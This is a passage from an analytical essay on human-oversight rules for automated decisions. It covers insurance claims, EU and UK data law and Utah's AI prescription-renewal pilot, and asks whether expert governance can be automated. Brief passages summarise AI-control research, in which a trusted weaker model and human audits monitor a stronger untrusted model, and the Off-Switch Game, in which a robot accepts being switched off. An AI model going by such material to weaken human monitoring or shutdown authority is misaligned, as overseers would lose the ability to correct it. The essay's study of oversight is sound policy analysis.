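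Arizona's enacted law does not mention AI, although an earlier version explicitly barred insurers from using it to deny claims. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) still fairly presents the result as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. But the final wording lets AI recommend a refusal if the director also forms their own judgement. An advantage of this wording is that it also covers recommendations from a junior employee or a simple checklist.

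### Complaints about content moderation

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform about its moderation decisions. Under Article 20(6), as Hannes Snellman reproduces it, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely" by automated means. The initial decision to remove content can still be fully automated.

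The Digital Services Act can naturally be read as requiring a person to consider each complaint. *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, argues against this reading because "supervision" can mean overseeing a process, and the Act's preamble requires human review of complaint-handling *systems*. Their reading is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "not solely", which apply to the decisions themselves. If software alone rejects a complaint, supervising the system doesn't obviously change how that decision was made.

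They also argue that reviewing every complaint is impractical, and cite a three-month period in which YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments. If users complained about 1% of those removals, spending one minute on each complaint would take about 430 full-time reviewers, which a large platform could afford. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 4,300. So platforms could probably have someone glance at every complaint, but Griffin and Stallman think a glance is worthless. They would rather have a smaller, better-paid team study representative samples and correct the software.

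### Review on request under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

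An automated decision can use health data only if the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. A medical insurer therefore can't rely on the contract exception alone.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

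The court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

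The judgment concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning could extend to a reviewer and a verifier in the same organisation. If reviewers refuse almost every request that the software marks for refusal, a court might treat the software's verdict as the decision. The judgment sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must depart from a score to avoid this. A low rate of disagreement also doesn't prove that reviewers are deferring to the software, since they may agree with it because it is usually right.

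### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive one on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations can now make many significant decisions automatically if they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including health data.

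A decision is "solely automated" if it has no *meaningful* human involvement, so a formal sign-off isn't enough to avoid the rules. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also require anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Under the practical test for employers in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it.

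The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a draft of its interpretation of the law for consultation in March 2026 as *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

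### One insurance claim under the three designs

Suppose a cardiologist asks an insurer to authorise a heart scan. A model reads the request and recommends a decision, a verifier checks the recommendation against the patient's records, and a router either issues the decision or sends it to a physician. The table compares what the insurer could automate under one law of each type.

| Step | Oversight by design (AI Act) | Reserved decisions (California) | Review on request (GDPR) |
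|---|---|---|---|
| Gather records and recommend a decision | Software | Software, using the patient's own records | Software, but its recommendation may count as the decision if staff nearly always follow it |
| Approve the scan | Software | Probably software | Software, with explicit consent or a specific law |
| Refuse the scan | Software, if overseers can intervene | Licensed professional | Software, with explicit consent or a specific law |
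| Reconsider a refusal | No rule in Articles 14 and 26 | Licensed professional, if the refusal stands | A person, if the patient asks |

The AI Act column assumes that the system is high-risk, which is uncertain. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* mentions risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but neither is the same as deciding a claim. In Arizona, the medical director would have to review the refusal personally. The director could read the model's recommendation but not simply adopt it.

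These rules also lead to very different numbers of reviews. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 requests and the model recommends refusing 1,500, including 150 that should be approved. Physicians spend fifteen minutes on each review and catch 70% of the errors in the cases they review. Under review on request, suppose 30% of wrongly refused patients and 10% of correctly refused patients challenge the decision.

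| Design | Refusals reviewed | Physician hours | Wrong refusals remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions | 1,500 | 375 | 45 |
| Review on request | 180 | 45 | About 118 |

Review on request costs far less, but it leaves most of the wrong refusals in place because 105 of the 150 patients never ask for a review. Under oversight by design, the outcome depends on the cut-off the insurer chooses, since the AI Act sets no number of reviews.

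None of the three designs requires the insurer to review its automatic approvals. This is defensible for payment decisions, because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. It would be a poor rule for prescription renewals, where a wrong approval can hurt the patient.

### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the promise of oversight legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. It gives agencies and vendors a false sense of security and lets them blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

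California's law could shift blame to individual reviewers. Insurers must give the treating physician the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for each refusal, which helps a cardiologist who wants to argue the case. But if the insurer expects that professional to handle 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or 90 seconds each, the letter holds out as responsible the person with the least control over the process.

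Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. In the insurance example, the insurer would have to show that physicians catch wrong refusals before it could cite their review as a safeguard.

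One reason to keep individual review is that it serves purposes other than accuracy. Griffin and Stallman quote a list by Crootof, Kaminski and Price of roles people can play in automated systems, which include giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, bearing responsibility and acting as a point of contact. An audit might also reveal that 10% of refusals are wrong, but it wouldn't get a scan for a particular patient who was wrongly refused one. Even Griffin and Stallman, who oppose reviewing every complaint, want users who lose their whole account to be able to appeal to a person.

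Imperfect reviewers can also be worth having. In the insurance example, they correct 105 of the 150 wrong refusals, and without them all 150 would stand. Green's first flaw is a stronger objection where reviewers catch almost nothing, or where an agency would not have used the algorithm without them.

Lawmakers can require both human review and institutional oversight. SB 1120 requires health plans to file their review procedures, including disclosures about AI, with a state regulator for approval, and to show them to the public on request. This resembles Green's proposal, although his was for government agencies and the regulator's approval is not a public vote. SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the tool's performance, but not to measure how many errors the physicians catch, which is the evidence Green would demand first.

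### Records that show a review was real

An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq separates three things that organisations call a "control": the written promise of review, the process for carrying it out, and the evidence that the process operated in a given case. An organisation may promise human review in its policy but use software that makes approval practically automatic. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports a similar problem in AI Act compliance, where teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

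For the refused heart scan, a useful record would include:

- the model's recommendation, its version, and the documents that the physician could see;
- the physician's identity, relevant qualifications and authority to overturn the recommendation;
- when the physician opened the case, which records they opened, and when they decided;
- the decision, with reasons that refer to this patient;
- proof that the refusal did not go out before the decision, and that an overturned recommendation led to an approval.

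Any of these can mislead on its own. A case may stay open for fifteen minutes while the physician is away, and software can write the reasons. According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, insurers in Arizona must keep records that identify the medical director responsible for refusing prior authorisation, but no longer need the director's signature on the refusal. Such a record shows who was responsible, but not whether that person exercised independent judgement. Evidence that the director opened the patient's test results as well as the model's summary would be more convincing.

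Patterns across many cases are harder to fake. If an audit finds that 10% of recommended refusals are wrong, a physician who catches 70% of the wrong ones should overturn about 7% of the recommendations. The chance that she would overturn none in 200 is less than one in a million. But if only 2% were wrong, she would overturn none in 200 about 6% of the time, even if she read carefully. An overturn rate is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of the error rate or a test with planted errors.

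The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Those logs may not show what the reviewer did. If a patient challenges a refusal after eight months, an insurer that deleted all its records after six may be unable to show that anyone read the request.

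## Whether expert governance can itself be automated

A law can oblige an organisation to put people in charge of an automated system, but that doesn't show that the system needs them. If software can check outputs, it might also be able to define errors, run audits and decide when to stop. The argument against this has four premises:

1. Someone must decide what counts as an error and how serious each kind is.
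2. An organisation must validate a verifier against something outside the verifier.
3. Conditions change, so a validation goes out of date.
4. Someone must have authority to stop the system and answer for the harm it does.

On this argument, better verifiers reduce the need for experts to check individual outputs but don't remove the need for expert governance. But none of its premises is about experts. A manager could set the standards, a database could supply the outside information, and an insurer could pay for the harm. So each premise needs a further reason why the person involved should know the subject.

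Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend a similar argument with a broader conclusion in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They use *anchor* to mean any point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter an autonomous system. They conclude that software can do the routine checking, but that "people or institutions" must keep the authority to set and revise the system's goals. This conclusion leaves open how much those people need to know about medicine or law.

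### Deciding what counts as an error

Suppose verifier A lets through 90 letters with a wrong clinic address and 10 that omit an allergy, while verifier B lets through 40 and 20. A is better if a missing allergy is more than five times as bad as a wrong address, and B is better if it is less than five times as bad. More testing would make these counts more precise, but it wouldn't show how much worse a missing allergy is than a wrong address.

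Part of that question is factual. A physician, or a model with enough records, can estimate how often omitting an allergy leads to a reaction. The rest is a value judgement about how many delayed letters are worth accepting to prevent one reaction. Physicians understand what is at stake, but the patients who bear the delays and the reactions have at least as good a claim to decide.

The dispute over Utah's prescription pilot mixed a medical question with a question about acceptable risk. According to Hooper Lundy (2026), a law firm, the medical board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. That claim is reasonable, but the state was comparing the AI with the care patients would otherwise get, and the board's expertise can't settle how much risk to accept in return for easier access.

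A model could draft the list of errors and might predict the experts' rulings. If its predictions matched a medical board's decisions 99% of the time, the board could approve most drafts in minutes. Li and colleagues distinguish between clarifying an existing intention, which supplies information, and setting or revising a goal, which requires authority. An accurate prediction of the board's decision is information, and it becomes a standard only when someone with authority adopts it. The first premise therefore still holds, although it may require only a few hours of experts' time.

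### Validating a verifier without expert labels

Li and colleagues give a short proof of the second premise. If two cases leave identical records but only one is sound, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. More monitors reading the same record don't help. Their example is a reference in a bibliography, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. They cite an audit in which about one in 277 biomedical papers published early in 2026 cited a work that didn't exist.

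Software can resolve the doubt about a reference by searching the literature. Similarly, two patients on a blood thinner may give the AI the same answers although one has failing kidneys and doesn't know it. A blood test would tell them apart. In both examples, the monitor lacks information that doesn't have to come from an expert.

The second premise therefore gives little support to expert governance where reliable outcomes become known on their own. When software reconciles payments, for example, it is soon clear whether the accounts balance. Li and colleagues put such work in the lowest of their five tiers of oversight, where people review the specification in advance and checks during operation can fall almost to zero.

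Medical outcomes are much less informative than physician audits. Suppose 2% of patients go into hospital each month for other reasons, and a wrong renewal adds two percentage points to a patient's risk. If the share of wrong renewals doubles from 1% to 2%, the monthly admission rate rises only from 2.02% to 2.04%. The state would need records on about 7.8 million patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level. Each group would be more than twice Utah's population. Physicians who recognised every wrong renewal could detect the doubling equally well by auditing about 2,300 renewals before the change and 2,300 after.

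Someone also has to decide which outside information is worth collecting. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this question for patients' health records. Software could estimate how many errors the records would reveal, but deciding whether finding those errors justifies an access requirement that would exclude some patients is another value judgement.

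### How often experts have to look again

The third premise is true, but it doesn't imply that experts must see every case. If a new trial shows that two common drugs are dangerous together, some renewals that were right last month are now wrong, even though the requests haven't changed. Software that monitors only the requests won't detect this, but software that also reads new guidelines could flag it.

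Li and colleagues offer a formula for the distance between checks when an AI agent works through a long task. If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that all the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep that probability at or above a target *τ*, the organisation should check after at most

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*

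steps, rounded down. With a target of 50%, this allows 13 steps if *p* is 95%, 68 if it is 99% and 692 if it is 99.9%. There is no upper limit as *p* approaches 1, so a sufficiently reliable agent could work for a very long time between checks.

The formula assumes that the organisation knows *p*, but *p* changes with conditions, so a person or an automated system has to keep measuring it. If *p* slips from 99.9% to 99%, the guaranteed chance of 692 steps without an error falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

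Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. This is a reason to check repeatedly, but not to use people for the checking, since nobody has shown that experts can answer the question either. They accept that models can do the checking if an organisation settles for an answer that covers a limited period or gives only a probability, or for a verifier that sometimes abstains.

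Experts might therefore review a sample each month, and again whenever a drug, guideline or model changes. *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes making each review reusable by storing it in a *knowledge object*, a record of a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and limits, and who validated it. For example, a senior engineer could validate a warning about a database design once, and 99 other developers could rely on it. A developer who later finds an exception would add it to the record. Knowledge objects have not yet been shown to lower error rates, and a mistake by the engineer would reach all 99 developers.

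### The case for handing governance to software

A critic could accept all four premises and still want experts to do very little, because verifiers may become more accurate than the experts who oversee them. In the trial by Goh and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 alone already outscored the physicians who used it. An expert who can override a more accurate system can make its results worse.

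Suppose 5% of an AI's renewal decisions are wrong, and the physicians who review them correct 70% of the wrong ones but reverse 5% of the right ones. After review, 1.5% of all decisions are still wrong and another 4.75% have become wrong, so the error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. If the AI improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, and physicians still correct 70% of those, review reduces errors only if physicians reverse fewer than about 0.7% of the right decisions.

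Oversight also uses up the time that automation saves. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review works for narrow tools because the reviewer only has to judge whether a result makes sense in context. General-purpose AI does the analysis itself, so checking its work properly takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free. The paper presents this as a reason to distrust human review as a safeguard, but someone more in favor of automation could conclude that human review should be removed.

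Experts may also become scarcer. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an executive at Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's health-care providers to retire by 2035. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the first results of Utah's prescription pilot "very reasonable".

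Models can already do some of the work of governance. Rosset and colleagues tested an AI agent that could not match their expert at designing a verifier from scratch, but it improved the expert's finished version. Li and colleagues cite experiments in *AI control*, where a weaker trusted model and a limited number of human audits made a stronger untrusted model safer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes human oversight as "another verification stage whose reliability must itself be established". If human oversight does worse in tests than automated verification, it is fair to ask why humans should make the final decision.

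This is a strong case against having people who are less accurate than the system routinely review each case. It is a weaker case against expert governance, because the evidence on overrides comes from single decisions. A physician who judges individual renewals less accurately than a model may still be right to take a drug off the list, since that decision depends on both how often the model errs and how much harm is acceptable. Some of the harm from overrides may come from poor design. The survey cites a large study by Straitouri and colleagues in which an AI narrowed the options and a person chose among them, and the two together did better than either alone.

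But none of this shows that experts govern well. They might choose bad cut-offs or suspend a system for no good reason. An organisation could test them by asking physicians and a model to predict which drug classes will have the most errors in the next audit, then comparing both sets of predictions with the results.

The claim that a verifier is more accurate than experts also needs evidence from outside the verifier, such as laboratory results, later diagnoses or the agreed judgement of a panel. Once an organisation has that evidence for one kind of case, experts can stop reviewing most of those cases, but the evidence doesn't cover new kinds of case and it goes out of date. If one model defines the errors, designs the audit and judges the sample, the audit will miss any error the model left out of its definition.

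### Correctness and accountability

Liu and colleagues, who proposed knowledge objects, argue that AI self-verification addresses correctness but not accountability. Even if AI could verify its outputs perfectly, they write, high-stakes fields would still need endorsement from a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

They are right to separate correctness from accountability. Correctness is a property of an output, while accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain a decision to another, put right any harm and accept a penalty for negligence. A prescription renewal can be correct on all the available evidence and still cause a rare reaction. A perfect verifier could show that the decision was sound, but it couldn't compensate the patient or lose a licence.

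A company can be accountable for what its software produces whether or not an employee has read it, so accountability doesn't require a person to endorse each output. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that customers could claim a discounted fare after a trip, which the airline didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

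Endorsement can even obscure who is responsible. The insurance physicians described earlier, with 90 seconds for each refusal, accept responsibility without having time to understand the case, so they meet only one of the two conditions that Liu and colleagues set. Li and colleagues call people in this position *moral crumple zones* because they risk taking a disproportionate share of the blame when a system fails.

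### Whether the accountable person has to be an expert

Legal responsibility doesn't require subject expertise, since a company or a state office can hold it. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee any of the four conditions for effective oversight in an account cited by *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025): the overseer must be able to change what happens, have access to the relevant knowledge, be in control of her own actions, and have suitable intentions.

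In Utah, a clinician can be the named prescriber of a renewal without controlling it. Under the pilot's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division accept that clinicians may be named as prescribers of renewals by the AI. The division will not discipline them merely for this, provided that they don't deal directly with patients or other health-care providers. This is fair, because once prior approval ends, the named clinician may know nothing about a particular renewal. But the patient then can't tell from the name whether a clinician considered her case. HealthDay reports that the acne prescriptions in Nolla's pilot also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them.

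Doctronic is mainly responsible for harm. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue the company, and Fortune (2026) reports that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, still found the contract unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes meant to clarify liability. TechTarget also cites Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who wants a licensing framework for AI itself. A regulator could then suspend the AI's licence, but the company would still have to pay any damages.

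Subject expertise matters more for deciding when to stop the AI. Suppose five patients on the same blood thinner report bleeding in one month. An insurer can estimate the cost, but only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether five is normal for that drug or a sign that the AI is missing something. Li and colleagues cite the Off-Switch Game, a mathematical model in which a robot that is unsure of its goal does better if it lets a person switch it off, provided the person judges correctly. An official who can't recognise a dangerous pattern doesn't meet that condition.

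However, the expert doesn't need to hold the power personally. In Utah, officials make the decisions with advice from physicians. The state's AI office can't grant an agreement without the agency that regulates the field, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but that agency is also headed by an official. The arrangement can work, since comments from medical and pharmacy board members led the office to propose stricter rules for several drugs. But those proposals came in May, four months after launch, and earlier advice might have produced them before the first patient used the system.

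Knowledge outside medicine is also useful for oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers can be people who are trained to detect AI failures but are not experts in the task. A statistician may design a better audit than a cardiologist, but would need the cardiologist to judge the letters.

### Dividing the duties in a prescription-renewal system

The table divides the work for a system like Doctronic's after physicians stop approving each renewal in advance. The last column lists evidence that would justify leaving more of each duty to software.

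| Duty | What a verifier can do | What an expert must decide | Evidence for moving the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define errors | Draft definitions from guidelines, complaints and past corrections | Which omissions make a renewal unsafe and, with patients, how serious each is | Independent physicians and patients repeatedly find nothing important to add to the drafts |
| Check a case | Compare the dose with pharmacy records, look for interactions and escalate conflicts | Whether to renew in cases outside the guidelines | A randomised comparison finds no meaningful increase in harm without prior review |
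| Set the cut-off | Estimate errors and delays at each possible cut-off | How much risk to accept for each class of drug | Audits keep each class within its error limit while software adjusts the cut-off |
| Audit | Draw the sample, calculate the error rate and look for drift | Whether the sampled renewals were right, and what the AI failed to ask | Laboratory results or later outcomes reliably reveal the same errors |
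| Approve a model change | Rerun past requests and list the decisions that change | Whether the changes are acceptable and what new tests they need | Reruns of earlier updates predicted the errors that audits later found |
| Suspend the system | Pause renewals when a trigger fires | What the triggers are and when it is safe to restart | Past pauses were rarely needless, and experts rarely had to stop a fault that the triggers had missed |

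Utah's agreement is weak on model changes. Doctronic needs written approval to amend its proposal, but the proposal allows regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety parameters, and the use of clinical outcomes in the AI's training. It sets no separate test for a new version of the model. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption and the change gets less scrutiny than the original tool did.

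Software could reduce the physician time such a test takes. If the company reran 5,000 past requests and the new version decided 2% of them differently, physicians could read those 100 cases in about eight hours at five minutes each, compared with 417 hours for all 5,000. The rerun wouldn't reveal errors that both versions make. It also wouldn't show whether the new version asks patients worse questions, because the old conversations contain only answers to the old version's questions. Physicians would also need to read a sample of new conversations.

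Changing which cases experts review also depends on collecting the right evidence. For the last phase, Doctronic's proposal adds benchmarks for patient satisfaction and renewal time, which can't show whether less review is safe. A promised annual review of clinical outcomes is more relevant. The American College of Physicians asked the medical board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independently validated evidence supports them, so even a prominent critic accepts that evidence could change who checks a case. The state has since announced that outside evaluators will help oversee its pilots, KPCW reports.

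Software can safely have more freedom to stop renewals than to restart them. A needless pause delays some patients' tablets, which can do harm, but physicians can handle urgent requests in the meantime. A premature restart exposes every patient on the drug to the fault. A sensible rule might pause renewals of a drug after four errors in a monthly audit of 100, and leave the restart to officials advised by a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that the AI office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The agreement sets no pass marks for those benchmarks, so someone would have to choose the pass marks before software could apply such a rule.
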